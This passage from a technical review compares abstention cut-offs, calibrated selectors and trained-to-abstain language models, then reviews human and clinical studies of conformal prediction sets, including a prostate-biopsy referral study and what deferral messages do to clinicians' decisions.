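Wagner then required a system to answer at most 15 percent of the unanswerable questions and at most half of those it would get wrong. These limits apply to each kind of question separately, so they don't limit the error rate among the answers given. Llama-3.1-8B answered only 16 of the test questions correctly. A single cut-off on confidence met both limits but showed only 5 of those 16 answers (31 percent). Two cut-offs, one on confidence and one on answerability, showed 12 (75 percent). One score that combined both signals showed 13 (81 percent), but users can't learn from it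 why the system declined.

The two reasons for declining resemble ambiguity and novelty rejection for images. They call for different responses, since a user can look up a fact the model doesn't know but should drop a question with a false premise. When told to look for false premises, Llama-3.1-8B objected to 74 percent of the questions that had them, but also to 57 percent of the sound ones. When the system gave this instruction only for questions that the internal signal marked as doubtful, the figures were 42 and 14 percent.

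### A cut-off or a model trained to abstain

Developers can leave the model unchanged and apply a cut-off to a confidence score, or train the model to say "I don't know". Two studies from 2026 compare these approaches.

#### Learning to select answers

Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, scored Qwen3-14B with a rescaled version of the scheme that Jiang analysed. A right answer earned 1 − τ points and a wrong one lost τ, with the threshold τ set to 0.65 or 0.85.

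One approach used reinforcement learning, in which the model tries many replies and training favours those with higher scores. Another left the answering model unchanged and trained a second copy of it, the selector, on 8,000 graded answers to predict whether an answer is correct. The selector's probabilities were then calibrated on 500 other TriviaQA questions. The simplest approach asked the original model whether its answer was true and calibrated the resulting confidence in the same way.

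| Method | Answer rate, TriviaQA | Error among answers, TriviaQA | Average points, TriviaQA | Average points, NQ-Open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, told the threshold | 79.4% | 42.9% | −0.141 | −0.279 |
| Best of four reinforcement-learning variants | 27.6% | 22.1% | +0.009 | −0.023 |
| Cut-off on the model's own confidence | 20.2% | 23.0% | +0.024 | −0.031 |
| Cut-off on the learned selector | 30.9% | 14.5% | +0.042 | −0.012 |
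| Always abstain | 0% | None | 0 | 0 |

The selector answered more TriviaQA questions than the simple cut-off and made fewer mistakes, and its advantage held in all three training runs. Reinforcement learning results varied too much between runs to establish a gain from any of the changes tested. One difficulty is that the training signal compares each reply's score with the average score of other replies to the same question. If every sampled reply is an answer, raising τ lowers all the scores equally and the comparison does not change. The model therefore learns nothing about the larger penalty for a mistake until it has tried abstaining.

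On a second question set, NQ-Open, every method scored below a system that always abstains. Terven and colleagues had calibrated the probabilities only on TriviaQA. On the new questions, the selector still ranked right answers above wrong ones fairly well, but its probabilities no longer matched how often the answers were right, so the cut-offs were wrong. Calibrating again on NQ-Open questions might fix this, as it did for the tumour images, but Terven and colleagues did not try it.

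#### Comparison at the same answer rate

Zhang and colleagues compared cut-offs on a confidence score with three published methods that train a model to abstain. They used three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters and three sets of factual questions, and adjusted each cut-off until the system answered as many questions as the trained model. The table gives the average error among answers over the nine combinations of model and question set. Both cut-off columns use a probe of the model's internal activity as the score.

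| Method trained to abstain | Its error | Cut-off on the original model | Cut-off on a model trained only for accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | 29.0% | 24.8% | 20.9% |
| TruthRL | 26.9% | 31.5% | 26.0% |
| UCPO | 32.0% | 26.1% | 22.6% |

TruthRL, which uses reinforcement learning, did better than applying a cut-off to the original model. To find out why, the researchers separated the errors avoided by choosing well when to abstain from those avoided by answering better. Suppose a model gets 40 of 100 questions wrong and then has to decline 40. If it would have got 30 of the declined questions wrong, abstaining leaves ten errors among 60 answers. If training also corrects five of those ten, five remain.

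On average, 84.3 percent of the questions that TruthRL declined were ones the original model got wrong. The figure was 84.6 percent for a cut-off on semantic entropy and 59.5 percent for a cut-off on the probability of the model's own words. TruthRL was therefore no better than a good confidence score at selecting which questions to decline, and its advantage came from better answers.

This led Zhang and colleagues to train a model only for accuracy and then add a cut-off. Across TruthRL's three reward settings, their average error was 1.5 percentage points lower than TruthRL's, and their error was lower in 17 of 27 comparisons. The gain came from the reasoning model, Qwen3-8B, where their error was 5 points lower. TruthRL had a slightly lower error on the other two models.

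The cut-off is also easier to adjust, since a hospital that wants fewer errors can change it in seconds. Changing TruthRL's reward for abstaining required training a new model each time, and in eight of nine cases it moved the answer rate by less than five points.

#### Which guarantees hold

Neither study attached a guarantee to its error rates. The table lists what each approach can promise.

| Approach | What it guarantees | What it assumes |
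|---|---|---|
| Conformal cut-off of Xu and colleagues | The answer rate, on average | New questions resemble the calibration questions, and no two scores tie |
| Binomial cut-off | The error among answers, except with probability δ | Same source of questions, independent draws, and cut-offs listed in advance |
| Two cut-offs of Wagner | The shares of unanswerable and wrongly answered questions that get through, except with probability δ | The same, with both cut-offs fixed before the final check |
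| Cut-off on calibrated confidence | Nothing for a finite sample | Probabilities that stay accurate on new questions |
| Model trained to abstain | Nothing by itself | None |

A developer can still check a model trained to abstain by using its answers to fresh labelled questions to calculate a binomial limit on its error, just as for a single fixed cut-off. If the limit is too high, the developer has no cut-off to tighten and must retrain the model or add a cut-off.

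### What stored-data experiments cannot show

Most of these experiments split one dataset at random into calibration and test examples. The random split makes them exchangeable, so good results mainly confirm that the mathematics and code are right. They don't show that exchangeability will hold in use. The tests on images from other clinics and on NQ-Open did check this, and performance dropped in both.

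A guarantee on answers also depends on how accurate the labels are. Terven and colleagues graded answers by exact match with a list of accepted answers. A reviewer, assisted by ChatGPT, checked 150 responses and found that 40 the automatic grading had marked wrong were right. The sample was not representative, so it does not give an overall grading error, and correcting these labels left the selector's advantage on TriviaQA almost unchanged. But a binomial limit computed from such labels would bound the rate of mismatches with the list, not the rate of false answers. *Certified Against Which Oracle?* makes the same point about database queries, where the reported risk depends on the test used to decide whether a query is correct.

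The language models in these studies had at most 14 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading models of 2026. Phillips et al. and Wagner both caution that larger models may fail differently, so the error rates reported here are weak evidence about the strongest current systems.

Stored data also don't record what happens after a system declines to answer. The scoring rules give an abstention a fixed value, such as zero points, whether the next step is a quick search or a biopsy. A doctor who receives the set {benign, malignant} may look more carefully, order a test or ignore the system. Those reactions determine whether the set was useful, and only studies with people can measure them.

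## Studies with people and in clinics

### Sets drawn from a long list of labels

Researchers have tested conformal sets on people mainly in tasks with ten to 1,000 possible labels. In *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024) report a randomised trial that covered three tasks, with 450 paid participants and an analysis plan fixed in advance.

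| Task | Possible labels | Model's accuracy alone | Set coverage | Average labels per conformal set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name the object in a photograph shown for 0.22 seconds | 20 | 83.3% | 94.1% | 1.68 |
| Name the emotion in a Reddit comment | 10 | 67.2% | 91.8% | 2.49 |
| Say what a name in a Wikipedia sentence refers to, such as a company or an athlete | 20 | 91.1% | 98.2% | 1.82 |

(The main text gives ten labels for the third task, but the appendix lists 20.)

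Each task had three groups of 50 people. One group got no help, one saw the model's three most likely labels, and one saw a conformal set. The researchers chose α so that the conformal sets would contain the correct label about as often as the three-label lists did. Participants knew this rate but saw no scores. They could choose any of the 10 or 20 labels, and they learned the correct answer after each choice.

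People with conformal sets were more accurate than people with three-label lists in all three tasks. Cohen's d, which is the gap between two group averages divided by the typical spread within a group, was 0.5, 0.4 and 0.7. By convention these are medium effects. When people with conformal sets were compared with people who had no help, Cohen's d was 0.8, 1.0 and 1.0. On the emotion task, accuracy was 59.1 percent with conformal sets and 55.4 percent with three-label lists.

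Conformal sets did not reliably save time. People who had them were the fastest group on two tasks, but the difference was statistically significant only for classifying names. On the emotion task, the group without help was fastest. The model alone was more accurate than people who had its sets on two of the three tasks, including the emotion task, where it was right 67.2 percent of the time.

The sets helped most when they contained a single label. When Cresswell and colleagues repeated the emotion task with a less well-tuned method, the average set size rose from 2.49 to 2.77 labels and people's accuracy fell to 56.9 percent. People did about equally well with both methods on sets of the same size, so accuracy fell because there were fewer single-label sets.

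### Why the benefit does not carry over to two labels

Someone who guesses at random among 20 labels is right 5 percent of the time. A set of two labels that contains the right one raises this to 50 percent. With only two possible labels, the person starts at 50 percent, and a set containing both labels doesn't improve their chances.

With two labels, the trial's main comparison, between conformal sets and fixed-length lists, would also disappear. A list that always shows only the top label is right as often as the classifier is, and if α is set to give the same coverage, the plain conformal score also gives every input its top label. A list that always shows both labels never misses, and a conformal method that may never miss must also return both labels every time. In either case, the two groups would see the same thing. The trial's evidence that conformal sets are better than fixed-length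 lists therefore doesn't apply to problems with two labels.

#### Making people choose from the set

In *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets*, Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez (2023) asked whether people should be free to choose a label outside the prediction set. Their 2,751 participants made 194,407 predictions about images with 16 possible labels. In the strict version, people had to choose a label from the set. In the lenient version, they could also choose "Other" and pick a label outside it. People without help were right 76.0 percent of the time, and the classifier was right 84.8 percent of the time.

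The strict version gave higher accuracy at every competitive value of α, although it guarantees a wrong answer whenever a non-empty set omits the true label. This suggests that people lost more accuracy by choosing outside sets that contained the true label than they gained by choosing outside sets that omitted it. However, these participants were less accurate than the classifier, and a more accurate specialist might do better with the freedom to disagree.

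With two labels, the strict version is a classifier that abstains. The system decides every case whose prediction set contains one label, and the person decides the others without help. At α = 5 percent, the system would make 50 errors on the 1,000 lesions from the worked example, and a doctor could not correct them even if she could see that some of those labels were wrong.

The study also describes a way to choose α by measuring how accurate people are with different values. Its search algorithm assumes that anyone who finds the right label in a large set would also find it in a smaller set that still contains it. One answer therefore shows what would have happened at many other values of α, so the search needs fewer trials. In the strict version with two labels, the assumption always holds, because a person given only the right label cannot choose wrongly.

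#### Sets against a single prediction with its confidence

For two-label problems, the more relevant comparison is between a prediction set and the top label with its confidence score. *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling* (Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2024) included this comparison in a study with 600 participants and 1,000 possible labels. Each participant labelled 16 images, 12 of which had distortions, such as blur or snow, that the model had not been calibrated for. One group saw no predictions. The others saw the top label with its score, the ten most likely labels with their scores, or a 95 percent conformal set without scores.

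| Images | No predictions | Top label and score | Ten labels and scores | Conformal set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 41% | 63% | 64% | 66% |
| Distorted and hard, smaller sets (30 labels on average) | 23.6% | 16.9% | 36.3% | 45.1% |
| Distorted and hard, larger sets (91 labels on average) | 52.2% | 40.9% | 30.1% | 51.1% |

The overall figures depend on the mix of images, which the researchers deliberately balanced between easy and hard. On easy distorted images, both displays always contained the right label, but people shown the top label were right 89.6 percent of the time, compared with 79.5 percent for people shown prediction sets.

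The sets did better on hard distorted images because the top label was almost always wrong there, while the sets still contained the right label for nine images in ten. With 1,000 labels, a person who rejects the top label has 999 others to search, whereas with two labels only one remains. When the sets were large, people did no better with them than with no predictions.

An earlier experiment by Babbar and colleagues, which Zhang and colleagues describe, found that people trusted prediction sets more than single predictions and rated them as more useful. The experiment had 15 people per group, too few to detect a difference in accuracy. None of these experiments compared prediction sets to a probability that stayed calibrated on the hard images.

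### What people do when the system declines

No published experiment appears to have shown people prediction sets containing both labels in a two-label task, or to have compared such sets with an explicit "I don't know". The closest evidence comes from two studies in which people were told that a system, which did not use conformal prediction, was leaving the decision to them.

#### Is there an animal in the picture?

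In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021) asked people whether photographs from automatic wildlife cameras contained an animal, which is a two-label task. The system deferred when its score fell between two cut-offs, the same kind of middle range that produces both-label sets. In a simulation on stored labels, deferring 1 percent of images gave higher accuracy than either the model alone (97.2 percent) or a single person alone (96.1 percent).

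Each participant then judged 80 images on which the model had deferred, 20 under each of four conditions. The screen showed no message, a message that the model had deferred, the model's prediction, or both. People were most accurate when they saw only the deferral message.

This is the best available evidence that a both-label set could help, since such a set also signals doubt without naming a label. But the researchers chose the 80 images so that the model was right on half of them. Its predictions on these images were therefore no more informative than coin flips, so hiding them withheld nothing useful. In the worked example with 1,000 lesions, the top label was right for 60 to 78 percent of both-label sets, depending on α. Hiding a label that is right that often could do harm, which the experiment did not test.

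#### Treating patients who are short of breath

*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) studied 259 clinicians who decided how to treat patients with acute respiratory failure. Each patient could have pneumonia, heart failure, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, or any combination, so a case involved three yes-or-no decisions. Every clinician first treated three patients without AI, then six more with a model that scored each condition from 0 to 100. One group saw all the scores, while the other saw some of them replaced with the words "the model defers to you".

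The main results are for conditions the model usually got wrong. Clinicians without AI made the right treatment decision 62 percent of the time. Seeing the model's wrong scores lowered this to 50 percent. Showing the deferral message instead of the scores recovered part of the lost accuracy, but clinicians then left more conditions untreated than they had without AI. This increase was largest among clinicians who had not used AI in their practice before.

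The clinicians had to confirm that a deferral did not mean the model had predicted that the condition was absent. The deferral message still seems to have made them less likely to treat. This matters for both-label sets because researchers who simulate referral usually assume that a doctor who receives an undecided case decides as they would without AI.

The finding is limited because the researchers used the true diagnoses to choose which scores to withhold, so about 89 percent of the hidden scores were wrong. A real system has to rely on its own uncertainty, and would also hide many correct scores. In addition, the cases without AI always came first, so fatigue or practice could explain part of the difference between them and the later cases.

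### Prostate biopsies: single labels as answers

Clinical studies of conformal prediction mostly use stored cases. They count a single-label set as the system's answer and any other set as a referral to a doctor. Olsson, Kartasalo and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating diagnostic uncertainty in artificial intelligence assisted pathology using conformal prediction*, applied this rule to prostate biopsies, which the system labelled benign or cancer. They calibrated each label separately, on 471 benign biopsies and 366 with cancer, and set the confidence level at 99.9 percent. The first test set came from the same laboratory and scanners as the training data. The second contained rare tissue types that pathologists also find difficult.

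| | Ordinary biopsies | Rare tissue types |
|---|---|---|
| Biopsies | 794 | 179 |
| Errors if the system always answers | 14 (1.8%) | 44 (25%) |
| Referred because the set contains both labels | 175 (22%) | 143 (80%) |
| Errors among single-label sets | 1 of 619 (0.2%) | 3 of 36 (8%) |

The study reports the last row as shares of all biopsies, 0.1 and 2 percent. The system did not clear any of the benign samples that resemble cancer. All 33 of its correct single labels in that group were for cancers.

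One error in 619 answers on ordinary biopsies is a good result, but it is also compatible with a true error rate of up to about 0.8 percent (95 percent binomial limit, treating the biopsies as independent). The evidence is weaker still because the biopsies came from only 123 men.

#### Was the calibration set large enough?

At 99.9 percent confidence, the standard method needs at least 999 calibration examples of a label before it can rule that label out. The study had far fewer of each, so every biopsy should have received both labels.

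Olsson and colleagues describe the p-value as the proportion of calibration scores that are more extreme than the new one, which can explain the published sets. This proportion leaves out the new example itself, so the p-value can be zero. The system then drops a label only when the new biopsy is more extreme than every calibration example with that label. By the ranking argument, this happens to a new cancer with probability 1/367, so the rule supports 99.7 percent confidence for cancers, not 99.9. The system missed one of 354 cancers, or 0.28 percent.

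#### Any pair of cut-offs would have done the same

The score in this study was the predicted probability. With two labels, the rule therefore refers every biopsy whose predicted probability of cancer lies between two cut-offs. The calibration cancer that looked most benign sets one cut-off, and the benign calibration biopsy that looked most like cancer sets the other. Placing the same cut-offs directly on the score would refer the same 175 biopsies and make the same error.

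The gain came from the classifier's ability to rank easy biopsies above hard ones. Conformal prediction provided a way to set the cut-offs and a guarantee for each label, though a weaker one here than stated. Olsson and colleagues did not compare their sets with a plain cut-off. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* cites the study as an example of using single-label sets as a filter, a practice it rejects.

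Two figures from the study's counts would each be more informative to a pathologist than the set "benign or cancer". If the system's one remaining error was among the original 14, the other 13 were among the 175 referred biopsies, so the top label was right for 162 of them, or 93 percent. Also, 50 of the 175 (29 percent) were cancers, compared with 45 percent of the whole test set.

### Other scanners and other hospitals

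Olsson and colleagues also tested slides from a different scanner, from another laboratory, and from a hospital in Stavanger, Norway. In all three cases, the prediction sets missed the true label more often than the chosen error rate allowed. The researchers propose using these excess errors as a warning. A statistical test comparing the new predictions with the calibration predictions needed 49 slides to detect the new scanner, 10 for the other laboratory and 12 for Stavanger. A hospital could run such a test before relying on the system, but if the test detected a difference, the hospital would have to recalibrate or retrain the system.

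Newer studies report similar failures.

- **Skin lesions, several labels.** *Reliability-Audited Explainable AI for Multi-Class Skin-Lesion Triage* (2026) used a 90 percent target. On images from the original source, set coverage was 90.4 percent and 51 percent of sets had one label. On images from other devices, set coverage fell to 84.2 percent and the single-label share to 26 percent. A separate abstention rule answered 32 percent of the original cases with 97.9 percent accuracy, and 11.5 percent of the outside cases with 93.0 percent accuracy.
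- **Pancreatic cancer, two subtypes.** *A Generalizable and Interpretable Framework for Molecular Subtype Classification* (2026) abstained on empty and both-label sets. With a target of 95 percent on patients from a different cohort, set coverage reached only about 85 percent.
- **White blood cells, several labels.** *High performance white blood cell classification using ensemble CNNs* (2026) recalibrated on 1,000 outside images. Set coverage returned to 94.6 percent at a 95 percent target, but 6.4 percent of sets now had more than one label, compared with none on the original data.

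The skin-lesion system became more cautious on unfamiliar images, although not cautious enough. The failure was worse in the pancreatic study, where one of the four methods gave every patient a single label at the 95 percent target. It therefore referred nobody, and about 15 percent of its labels were wrong. A referral rule cannot protect patients if the classifier is as confident on the new cohort as on the old one.

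*Toward uncertainty-aware clinical decision support for treatment response prediction in metastatic NSCLC* (2026) predicted whether patients with advanced lung cancer would respond to treatment. It set the target coverage at 80 percent because the group was small and a target of 90 or 95 percent would have left many more patients with both labels. It also turned empty sets into both-label sets instead of giving them the more likely label. In *Conformal prediction enables disease course prediction and allows individualized diagnostic uncertainty* (2025), a study of multiple sclerosis, the observed error was close to the target error, and the share of single-label sets again fell as the confidence level rose.

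### From stored cases to live use

These clinical studies, like the other experiments on stored data, do not show how well doctors decide the referred cases. Olsson and colleagues estimated the combined performance of the system and a pathologist by assuming expert-level accuracy on the referred biopsies, and list the lack of a prospective test as a limitation.

The size of the benefit depends on that assumption. Olsson and colleagues cite an error rate of 2 percent for pathologists. At that rate, a pathologist would get three or four of the 175 referred biopsies wrong. Adding the system's one error gives a total of four or five, compared with 14 for the system alone and about 16 for a pathologist who read all 794. But pathologists may also find the referred biopsies hard, since these are the ones the classifier found hard. If the pathologist were wrong on 7.4 percent of them, the total would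 be 14, the same as for the system alone.

The study by Jabbour and colleagues gives a reason to doubt that doctors will read referred cases the same way they read others. If pathologists reacted to "benign or cancer" as the clinicians in that study reacted to a deferral, they would miss more cancers, and this would not show up in the total number of errors. It is also unclear whether doctors using the system in practice would keep checking its single-label answers and notice the rare wrong one. A trial could settle these points by randomly assigning doctors to see a both-label set, a plain statement that the system declines to answer, or a calibrated probability for the same cases, and by counting missed cancers and needless treatments separately.
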